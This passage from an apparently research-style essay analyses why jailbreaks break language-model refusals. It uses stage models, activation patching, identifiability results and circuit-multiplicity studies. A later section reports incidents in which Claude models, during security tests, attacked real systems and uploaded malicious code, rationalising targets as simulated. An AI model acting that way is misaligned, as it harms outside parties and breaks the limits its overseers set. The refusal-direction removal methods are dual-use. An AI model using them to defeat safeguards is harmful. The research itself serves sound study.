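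For a small set of edits, a researcher could test every subset and keep the smallest ones that restore refusal. Six edits have only 64 subsets, including the empty one. This would identify any unnecessary edits among the six, but it wouldn't find other sets made from features that LOCA never chose. Reiter's method would list every minimal diagnosis. The firearms case already has two sets, one at each layer. They may be the same mechanism at different depths or two separate ways to stop the jailbreak, and LOCA doesn't show which.

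The number of edits also doesn't indicate how many stages are faulty. If *B* and *V* have both failed, one edit that turns on *r* can restore the refusal. But one fault in *B* might take eight edits to repair if the model needs to recognise the harm at several tokens.

To find which stage an edit acts on, a researcher could make the edit and then measure *h* and *r* in later layers. An edit that raises both probably acts on recognition, while one that raises only *r* acts later. The researcher could also ask the model the harm question that Zhao and colleagues asked their steered models. If the edit changes the model's answer as well as its willingness to comply, the edit belongs with *B*.

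### Why a successful repair doesn't prove a fault

The pharmacist who thinks a forged prescription is genuine might still withhold the pills if her manager told her to. The manager's order would prevent the mistake, but it wouldn't show that she had known about the forgery and lacked the will to refuse. Similarly, an edit to *r* can prevent the harmful answer by acting at a later step than the one that failed.

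Testing harmless requests helps to distinguish repairing a stage from forcing a refusal. If the researcher turns *r* on directly, the model should refuse harmless requests too, even when {*V*} is the right diagnosis. An edit that repairs *V*, by letting *h* affect *r* again, should restore refusals only for harmful requests. Gemma's rise of 87.4 points looks like forcing. The three Llama heads look more like repair, though it is uncertain what they do. LOCA's tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show whether its edits repair a stage or force refusals.

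A repair can also succeed by disrupting the jailbreak. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, shows how easily this can happen, using maths problems instead of harmful requests. Misleading text around each problem made a model give the wrong answer when it could otherwise solve the problem. Tai then replaced one vector at the start of the model's answer and counted how often the right answer came back. The table gives two cases for Llama-3-8B, with 100 problems each.

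| Replacement vector | Misleading riddle | Misleading worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| From the same problem without the misleading text | 45% | 70% |
| Random, of similar size | 42.3% | 52% |
| All zeros | 31% | 52% |
| From another layer of the clean run | 50% | 12% |

With the riddle, the true vector did hardly better than a random one. A researcher who had tried only the true vector would have seen 45% recovery and might have concluded that the vector held the missing information. With the worked examples, the true vector beat a random one by 18 points, but most of the recovery still didn't depend on using the true vector. Tai also proves that testing true vectors alone, at any number of layers, can't show whether random ones would have done as well.

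The same could happen with a jailbreak that depends on a delicate combination of instructions. Almost any disturbance might break it, and the model would then refuse as usual. Researchers should therefore try random vectors at the chosen site, as well as the random sites that Chowdhury and colleagues used.

They also need prompts that played no part in choosing the edit. The researchers fixed their choice of Llama heads before testing it on 258 reserved requests, where harmful answers fell by almost as much as the 55.5 points on an earlier set of 128. But 230 of the 258 had appeared in earlier analyses that may have guided the search. LOCA fits its edits to a single prompt, so they could be tested on other requests that use the same jailbreak. If the edits restored refusal there too, that would suggest a shared fault, but failure wouldn't refute the original diagnosis, which applies only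 to the original prompt.

### Reversing the transfer

Researchers can also try to break a refusal by copying the suspected state from the jailbreak into the plain request. This isn't simply the same test backwards. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different effects. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. Then

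$$\underbrace{Y_{\text{plain}} - Y_{\text{plain, broken}}}_{\text{effect of breaking}} = \underbrace{Y_{\text{jailbreak, restored}} - Y_{\text{jailbreak}}}_{\text{effect of restoring}} + \mathrm{INT},$$

where INT is the interaction between the edited component and the rest of the model. Imagine two components that both support refusal, and a jailbreak that disables both:

| The model refuses if | Restoring one on the jailbreak | Breaking one on the plain request |
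|---|---|---|
| Either component works | Refusal returns (1) | Nothing changes (0) |
| Both components work | Nothing changes (0) | Refusal stops (1) |

INT is −1 in the first row and +1 in the second, so a researcher who tries only one direction would miss the component's role in one of the two cases.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the two directions rank attention heads almost identically when the prompts differ by a single word. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation between the rankings fell to 0.15 in one version of GPT-2. A plain request and a jailbreak usually differ by far more than one word, so the rankings are likely to disagree.

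Copying the Llama heads' outputs from the run with the jailbreak's scenario into the run without it raised harmful answers by 20.5 points, much less than the 56.2-point drop from copying them the other way. Other parts of the model may maintain the refusal when these heads fail. With a persona in the prompt, an MLP in layer 13 showed the opposite imbalance. Removing the scenario's effect there cut harmful answers by 5.4 points, while inserting it raised them by 26.7.

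A failed repair may also mean that the edit was too narrow. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with two possible answers and told them to withhold the right one. Copying the vector at one position from a run in which Qwen2.5-7B answered made it answer every time. Copying from a run in which it refused produced no explicit refusals with one position, but produced them in 84% of cases with three. When the model was told to give the wrong option instead of refusing, copying one position was enough in both directions.

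These refusals followed a direct instruction, so they may not work like refusals from safety training, although Liu and colleagues saw a similar imbalance with harmful prompts. The result could help explain why the repairs by Chowdhury and colleagues often worked, since they edited all the assistant-start tokens (three to seven, depending on the model). It also weakens the rule that a failed repair of *r* means a fault in *P*. Before concluding that *P* is at fault, a researcher should try a wider edit, as in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), which patches one, three or six tokens at one or three layers.

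Each token or layer added to the patch copies more of the plain run into the jailbreak. A wide enough patch will restore the refusal whichever stage was at fault, because it has replaced the jailbreak with the plain request.

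## When behaviour cannot separate the stages

A tester with only black-box access can't restore a signal inside the model. Sending more prompts reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help when two diagnoses predict the same replies to every prompt.

A diagnosis is identifiable if the available tests can rule out every other candidate. Diagnoses that the tests can't tell apart form an ambiguity group. These groups depend on which tests are available. For example, {*B*} and {*V*} are in the same group for someone who sees only whether the model complied, but not for someone who can also read *h* reliably.

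Suppose a researcher somehow knew whether the model would refuse or comply with every possible harmful prompt. Three accounts would fit the whole record:

| *h* is present | *r* is present | Stage that fails when the model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Only on prompts the model refuses | Only on prompts the model refuses | *B* |
| On every harmful prompt | Only on prompts the model refuses | *V* |
| On every harmful prompt | On every harmful prompt | *P* |

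Other behaviour, such as the model's answer when asked whether a prompt is harmful, can favour one account, but only if we assume that the answer reflects the same *h* that was present or absent during the jailbreak.

### Any values fit any behaviour

The best-known result of this kind comes from research on inferring what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person with three mathematical objects. The policy $\pi$ gives the person's action in every situation. The reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner covers everything that links the person's wants to their actions, including biases, poor foresight and false beliefs.

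Even an observer who already knows an agent's entire policy $\pi$ cannot learn anything about the reward from behaviour alone. For any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from it, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$.

Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three extreme pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy:

$$(p_\pi, 0), \qquad (p_g, R_\pi), \qquad (-p_g, -R_\pi).$$

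The planner $p_\pi$ outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward, so the reward can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The last pair reverses the signs of both $p_g$ and $R_\pi$, so the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

We can apply this to a model that refuses a plain request but complies with the jailbreak version. The first three rows are Armstrong and Mindermann's extreme pairs, and the last is closer to how a developer might describe the model.

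| Planner | Reward on the plain request | Reward on the jailbreak | What the model is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | 0 for either reply | 0 for either reply | It has reflexes and no values |
| Picks the higher reward | Refuse 1, comply 0 | Refuse 0, comply 1 | It values complying with jailbreaks |
| Picks the lower reward | Refuse −1, comply 0 | Refuse 0, comply −1 | It dislikes everything it does |
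| Picks the higher reward, except on jailbreaks | Refuse 1, comply 0 | Refuse 1, comply 0 | It values refusing, but the jailbreak disrupts its beliefs or planning |

The second row is closest to {*V*}. The last row could be {*B*} or {*P*}, since the planner includes beliefs as well as execution. So the theorem concerns separating values from the other two stages together. Separating *B* from *P* is a further problem inside the planner.

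Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the strange rows, even though they seem contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. A program for each extreme pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as a pair that fits the behaviour can be.

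A realistic account of a person is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. Reversing the signs of the realistic planner and reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants a thing from someone who wants the opposite but plans as if to avoid it. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, though we could invent a language in which the right answer happens to be short.

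Reiter's preference for minimal diagnoses doesn't help either, because {*B*}, {*V*} and {*P*} each contain one fault.

People can judge what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about how wanting leads to action, and call these normative assumptions. The stage model also relies on such assumptions, including that a model refuses a plain harmful request because it recognised the harm and committed to refusing. This excludes the reflex and the perverse planner, but the jailbreak could still have affected any of the three stages.

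One objection is that a language model is more than a policy. It has fixed weights that can be inspected, and they can't contain every mathematically possible planner. This is a good reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't help a tester who can see only its replies.

### The same choice from different beliefs and values

The strange planners aren't needed to create ambiguity. It also arises for an agent that reasons perfectly well.

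Suppose a model weighs the harm an answer might do against how useful the answer would be. Let $p$ now be the probability it gives to harm, $w$ the weight it puts on that harm, and $b$ the value of answering. It refuses when $p \times w > b$. In this invented example, $b$ is 2.5:

| Case | Probability of harm | Weight on harm | Product | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Refuses |
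| The jailbreak lowers the probability | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | Complies |
| The jailbreak lowers the weight | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Complies |

The middle row shows a change of belief and the last row shows a change of values, but the model does the same thing in both. A researcher could vary how useful the answer is and find the point where the model switches from refusing to complying. That would reveal the product, 1, but not which two numbers produced it.

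A richer set of choices doesn't solve the problem. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which a person's choices between bets fit a single set of probabilities. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that those probabilities are unique, and so can reveal the person's beliefs, only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever else happens. A farmer might value $100 more in a year when the harvest fails, and then the utility of money depends on the state of the world.

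Let a bet $f$ pay $f(s_i)$ in state $s_i$, and let $u$ be the person's utility. For any other probabilities $q$ that give every state some chance,

$$\sum_i p(s_i)\,u(f(s_i)) \;=\; \sum_i q(s_i)\left[\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,u(f(s_i))\right].$$

The two sides are equal for every bet, so someone with beliefs $p$ and utility $u$ makes the same choices as someone with beliefs $q$ and the rescaled utility in the brackets. For example, suppose a person is indifferent between a bet that pays *x* if it rains and *y* if it doesn't, and a bet with those prizes swapped, for any *x* and *y*. The obvious explanation is that they think the chance of rain is 1/2 and value prizes equally in either weather, but they would also be indifferent if they thought the chance was 1/3 and valued prizes 1.5 times as much in the rain and 0.75 times as much when it's dry.

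In a jailbreak, the two states are that the user will misuse the answer and that they won't. Savage's conditions don't determine how much weight the model's values give to misuse.

Baccelli describes some ways to recover an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. If an agent's actions change the probabilities, the rescaling generally requires different weights for different actions. An observer who assumes that the weights are the same for every action can sometimes recover the beliefs. The same argument works for some agents that don't maximise expected utility, such as one that judges each option by the least favourable of several probability distributions. It works even if these agents have no influence over what happens.

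Neither route looks promising for a chatbot. Baccelli's argument assumes that exerting influence has no downside, or the same downside however the agent does it. But when a chatbot makes misuse less likely by leaving out a dangerous step, it also makes its answer less useful. An observer would also have to know which decision rule the chatbot follows, if it follows one at all.

### Bounding beliefs when the goal is known

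Behaviour is more informative if we know what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer could then infer from behaviour. They assume the agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world and chooses whichever action that model predicts is best. They also assume that the observer can measure the utility the agent is maximising, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it trained.

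Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match everything observed in training but recommend different treatments for these patients. An observer who has only watched the AI in training can't tell which model it uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

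The observations still narrow the possibilities. Each treatment has a value from −1 to 1, which is positive if the AI prefers that treatment to the other. The observations raise the lowest possible value from −1 to −0.4 for one treatment and to −0.8 for the other. Neither treatment can be ruled out, because that would require the other's lowest possible value to be above 0.

The most relevant result for a diagnosis is that behaviour can limit how much harm an agent believes its action causes without determining it exactly. For outcomes that are either good or bad, Bellot and colleagues define this harm as the probability that the action turns out badly and a default action would have turned out well. Suppose refusing is the default and turns out well 90% of the time, while answering turns out well 60% of the time. A grounded agent must then believe the harm of answering is between 0.3 and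 0.4. (The formula printed in their theorem gives 0.5 to 0.6, which can't be right, since answering turns out badly only 40% of the time.)

The limits disappear when the assumptions fail. The agent's past behaviour doesn't rule out any action if the agent knows that part of its environment has changed but the nature of the change is unspecified, or if it pursues a goal of its own whose relation to the measured utility is unknown. When Bellot and colleagues assumed that the AI's own measure of health agreed with the official measure at least 90% of the time when the official measure was good, the lowest values fell to −0.64 and −0.82. Without any assumption about how the two measures were related, they fell to −1.

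### Recovering a world model from competent behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic result in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment, and they give a procedure for extracting that model.

The procedure offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, we could ask a robot to pull an unreliable lever 100 times, and to declare at the start whether it is aiming for the lever to work at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal. By repeating this with other cut-offs and seeing where the robot's choice switches, we can estimate roughly how often the lever works.

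More precisely, let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads to a given state and $\hat{P}$ the estimate recovered from the policy. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error could be as large as 0.75 for two-step goals, which is too large to be useful, but is at most about 0.07 for goals with 101 steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. In experiments in a small artificial environment, the procedure worked well even for agents that failed completely at some goals.

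This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because they start from the policy alone, while Richens and colleagues start from the policy and the goal and assume that the agent pursues the goal competently. It also doesn't contradict Bellot and colleagues, whose hardest cases involve environments the agent hasn't faced or what would have happened if it had acted differently.

The theorem recovers how the environment really works, not what the agent believes about it. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that does recover the agent's beliefs, by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. That would be more useful for a jailbreak, where the belief may be false. A jailbroken chatbot meets few of the assumptions behind either paper, however:

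| Assumption | To bound beliefs about harm | To recover a world model | A jailbroken chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | The observer measures the agent's utility | The observer sets the goal | Whether it still aims to avoid harm is part of the question |
| Competence | It picks the best action by its own model | It does well on multi-step goals | It may have lost a refusal while reasoning or answering |
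| Environment | Its beliefs were correct in training | Finite, stable and fully visible to the agent | Misuse happens after the conversation, where it can't see the result |

The first row is the most serious problem. An observer who assumes that the chatbot wants to avoid harm has already ruled out {*V*}.

Researchers could give the model a different goal that it will pursue even under the jailbreak, such as betting points over many rounds on which requests people will misuse. Its bets might reveal a good model of misuse. But Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that the policy contains a world model, not how the agent uses it. A model could predict misuse well when betting and still not represent the harm while it answers a jailbreak.

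### When goals and beliefs are both uncertain

We explain people's actions by what they want and what they believe, and if we know two of the three, we can often work out the third. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is much harder with language models. When a dog digs up a flower bed, we can guess it believes there is food there, because we know dogs want food. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the goal and the belief.

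A model's beliefs also seem to change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect was different. When they put Gemini in scenarios from a published test of honesty, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. They conclude that some prompts change what the model believes, while others make it play a role.

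A persona jailbreak could work through the model's beliefs or its values. If the prompt changes what the model believes about its situation, the diagnosis might be {*B*}. If the model still recognises the harm but treats complying as part of a performance, {*V*} is more likely. After the harmful answer, a researcher could tell the model to stop role-playing and ask it what it thinks of the request. But Smith and colleagues caution that a model may not consider whether a scenario is real until someone asks, so its reply wouldn't show what it believed earlier.

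With people, we can also compare words with actions. Someone who says a bridge is safe but won't walk across it probably doesn't believe it's safe. This comparison has no clear equivalent for a chatbot, because its judgement that a request is harmful and its harmful answer are both text. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that take actions through software tools, where the difference between speaking and acting is clearer.

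They also suggest that some of these questions may have no answer. In their view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. If so, a 0.1 chance of harm weighted 10 and a 0.5 chance weighted 2 may be equally good descriptions of one model, with no further fact about which is right. The stage model instead defines *h* as an internal signal, so there is a fact about whether the signal was present, even if no reply reveals it.

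### Changing the evidence and holding values fixed

To separate beliefs from values, an observer needs a change that affects only one of them, and the most natural choice is new evidence. Suppose we keep the jailbreak but add proof that the user will misuse the answer, which raises the probability of harm to 1. In the earlier example, if the jailbreak had lowered the probability, the product is now 10 and the model refuses. If it had lowered the weight, the product is only 2 and the model still complies.

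A refusal would therefore favour {*B*}. Continued compliance would favour {*V*} or {*P*}, because a model that can't carry out a refusal will comply whatever the evidence.

Decision theorists have used a related method in which the observer supplies the probability. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, ask what a person would choose if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities, and assume that these choices are consistent with the person's actual ones. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, extends the method to other kinds of outcomes. But according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 version depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability and doesn't guarantee a unique answer. According to the same paper, a different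 system does guarantee one. Karni and Schmeidler first designed that system, and the 2000 paper develops it further.

For a chatbot, we could add a statement to the jailbreak that one in three people who send this message will misuse the answer. Multiplying that probability by a weight of 10 gives about 3.3, and the model refuses, while a weight of 2 gives about 0.7, and the model complies. This works only if the model accepts the figure and applies the same weight as before.

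Both versions of the test work only if the model takes in the new evidence, the evidence does not change the weight on harm or the value of answering, and it does not trigger a refusal in some other way. For instance, an open statement of harmful intent might trigger a refusal through its wording alone. A researcher could check for this by putting the same statement next to a harmless request.

A jailbreak prompt usually can't serve as the change of evidence itself. The best candidate adds only a factual claim, such as that the user is a toxicologist. But this claim can change both the probability of misuse and the value of the answer, since a toxicologist has a proper use for it, so a change in behaviour needn't come from belief. If the answer's value, $b$, rises from 2.5 to 6, the model complies even though neither its belief about misuse nor its weight on harm has changed, a case that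 fits the definition of a value fault only loosely.

Other attacks are further from meeting the assumptions. A persona includes instructions to care about different things, so we can't assume the model's values stay fixed. An optimised suffix contains no evidence about the user, so we have no reason to expect it to affect only beliefs. It would be better to make small edits within a jailbreak, keeping the persona, scenario and instructions the same and changing one detail that bears on what the user will do with the answer.

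### A test of belief in Anthropic's security incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its researchers ran experiments similar to the one just described, on models that were taking actions as well as producing text.

These incidents were not jailbreaks, because nobody wrote a prompt to defeat a refusal. The models' task was to hack fictional targets, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The assessment doesn't cover the attack that AISI reported in its own testing of Mythos 5.

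In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) was the first account of three of the incidents. In it, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In the stage model, that would be {*B*}. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

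To test the explanation, Anthropic replayed the transcript up to chosen points, edited the evidence in front of the model and let it continue. Signs that the system was real, inserted just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, raised the share of runs in which the model said the system was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. The model's belief changed but its behaviour didn't, which suggests that the fault wasn't in *B*.

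But when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the code by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Both a belief fault and a value fault can explain this. With invented numbers, and the value of carrying on again set at 2.5:

| Evidence | Belief fault: weight 10 | Value fault: weight 3 | Action in both cases |
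|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | Continues |
| Signs that the system is real | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | Continues |
| Outright statement | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 3 = 3 | Stops |

The difference is how far the signs moved the model's belief. The 88% doesn't settle this, because it measures how often the model said the system might be real, not how likely the model thought that was. When the researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in 17% of runs with the added signs and 10% without them, a difference well within the margin of error. The lack of a clear difference favours the belief fault. But the model's answers may have understated its doubts. In another experiment, it acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer, and 13% otherwise.

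There is also some evidence for a fault in execution. The researchers inserted a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it. In the runs where it didn't stop, the model may have formed a commitment to stay within the limits that faded as it worked, or it may never have formed one.

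Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked, it usually said that the company was real and that it had permission.

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 accessed or attacked the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | About 67% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | About 23% |
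| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The business record made no difference, as we would expect if the model already believed the company was real. The drop after the notice suggests that the attack worked because the model falsely believed it had permission. But a notice forbidding access is both evidence that the model lacks permission and an order to stop. A model that already knew it lacked permission might still obey the order, so the test may have changed more than the model's beliefs.

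All of these edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. Anthropic also used language models to grade the results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

The stages are also hard to separate because Mythos 5's goals may have affected its beliefs. The researchers showed separate copies of the model every tool result from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. But the original model did describe the results as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions.

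Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. If that is right, we can't rely on new evidence to change beliefs independently of values, because the model's aims influence how it reads the evidence. The stage model has no path from *V* back to *B*, so it would record the false belief as {*B*} alone. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might train the model to recognise real systems, which it could already do when it saw the evidence in isolation.

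## When internal evidence cannot separate the stages

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to someone who sees only behaviour. The ambiguity between stages often remains even when a researcher has the model's weights and can see every number it computes, because several accounts of what those numbers mean can fit them equally well.

### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual methods for explaining a neural network lead to a single explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

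To explain a network's computation, researchers have to identify where it happens and what each part does. One approach is to first find a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that does the job without the rest, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when everything else was deleted. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

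The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researchers matched each step of the algorithm to some neurons, copied those neurons' activity from one input to another, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

In another of their XOR networks, one neuron has two valid labels. Two earlier neurons compute NAND (on unless both inputs are on) and NOR (on only if both inputs are off). The next neuron could be computing "NAND or NOR" or just copying NAND. The two descriptions would differ only if NOR were on while NAND was off, which never happens.

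The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median was 38 by the first approach and 8 by the second. With five neurons, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700, and the first figure is an undercount because the researchers skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation by the first approach, and fewer than 2% did by the second.

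Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. The researchers had expected this, since a network with more to compute should have less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which might limit the number of explanations too, but they are also vastly larger, which might allow more. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

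Méloux and colleagues caution that their networks differ drastically from language models, so the problem may not carry over. They add that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale needs to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest circuit did not leave only one candidate.

They also consider the reply that this doesn't matter, because an explanation only has to predict what the network does and let people control it. That standard is reasonable for a developer who wants to block one jailbreak, but it helps less in choosing between {*B*} and {*V*}, because those diagnoses should also predict which other attacks will work. Two explanations that agree on every input tested so far may disagree on the next one.

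### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether different reasonable methods lead to the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran this check on GPT-2 small, an old model with 32,491 connections between its components. The model's task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

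Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- how to score each connection's importance
- what to put in place of the connections left out
- which altered prompts supply the replacement values
- how to measure a circuit's success
- where to set the size cut-off
- which version of the prompts to use
- which random seed to use for sampling them

Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit.

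A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers contributed most and how many components took part. Two combinations chosen at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The circuits pointed mainly to the early layers in 47.9% of cases and to the late layers in 43.6%. Using the same measure of success throughout, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only the layers, in circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the methods detect something real, but analysts would still often contradict one another.

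Mahale concludes that these circuits are not interchangeable. If they were different descriptions of the same mechanism, they should get the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The figures support a weaker conclusion. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, about what guessing between the two names would give. Circuits that can't do the task provide little evidence of how the model does it. Accuracy rose with size to about 95%, and circuits that accurate agreed on up to 92% of examples. Their kappa was also low, but at that accuracy kappa mostly reflects which few examples each circuit gets wrong.

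Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from circuits that mostly worked well. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using rarer tokens for some and more common tokens for others. In the largest model, three circuits extracted from the same kind of input shared only 21% to 27% of their connections, but each did about as well on the others' test examples as on its own. In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Both studies may be right, because Makou and colleagues mainly changed the inputs, while Mahale also changed the method.

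Very different circuits can also perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits for the same name task, penalising overlap with those already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, and they were spread very differently across the layers. Each completed every sentence correctly with the rest of the model's connections switched off. Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are active side by side in normal operation. They may be, but a circuit's success in isolation doesn't show that the full model relies on it.

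### Sound measurements, wrong stage

A researcher may blame the wrong stage even if every measurement is accurate. The table gives four hypothetical cases derived from the stage model.

| What is true of the model | What the researcher finds on the jailbreak | Recorded diagnosis | Actual fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe reads harm information that the model doesn't use | *h* seems present, *r* is absent | {*V*} | {*B*} |
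| The "refusal" direction also carries harm | *h* is present, *r* seems present | {*P*} | {*V*} |
| Refusal depends on several directions, and the attack suppresses one that nobody measured | *h* is present, *r* seems present | {*P*} | {*V*} |
| A patch meant to restore *h* works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use | Refusal returns after the patch | {*B*} | {*V*} |

In the first and best-known case, harm information is present during a jailbreak, but in a place that no later layer reads. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network. We could say that *V* failed to read the harm information, or that *B* failed to put it where *V* could read it, and the definitions of the stages don't settle which description is right. A sensible convention is to count *h* as present only if the signal is in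 the place that drives refusals on plain requests, which puts the fault in *B*.

The second case could apply to Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which they acknowledge might represent harm. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) calls the same difference-of-means vector both a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction.

### Several directions that control refusal

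Wollschläger and colleagues also provide the main evidence for the third case. They found directions by training them to meet three goals, rather than by averaging activations. Adding a direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

They found regions of such directions, which they call cones. Each cone has a few basis directions at right angles, and any mixture of these with no negative weights also controls refusal. The Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although in smaller models the directions worked less reliably as the number of dimensions grew.

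Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When the researchers removed one refusal direction, the reading along another at right angles to it fell in later layers. They therefore looked for directions where removing one barely changed the reading along the other at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these independent directions made the model answer more harmful requests, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard refusal direction.

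Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to more than 1. On the plain request, each is 0.8. The jailbreak leaves the first at 0.8 but lowers the second to 0, so the total falls below 1 and the model complies. The model's commitment to refusing was too weak, but a researcher who measures only the first signal finds it unchanged and wrongly concludes that the model committed to refusing and then failed to carry it out.

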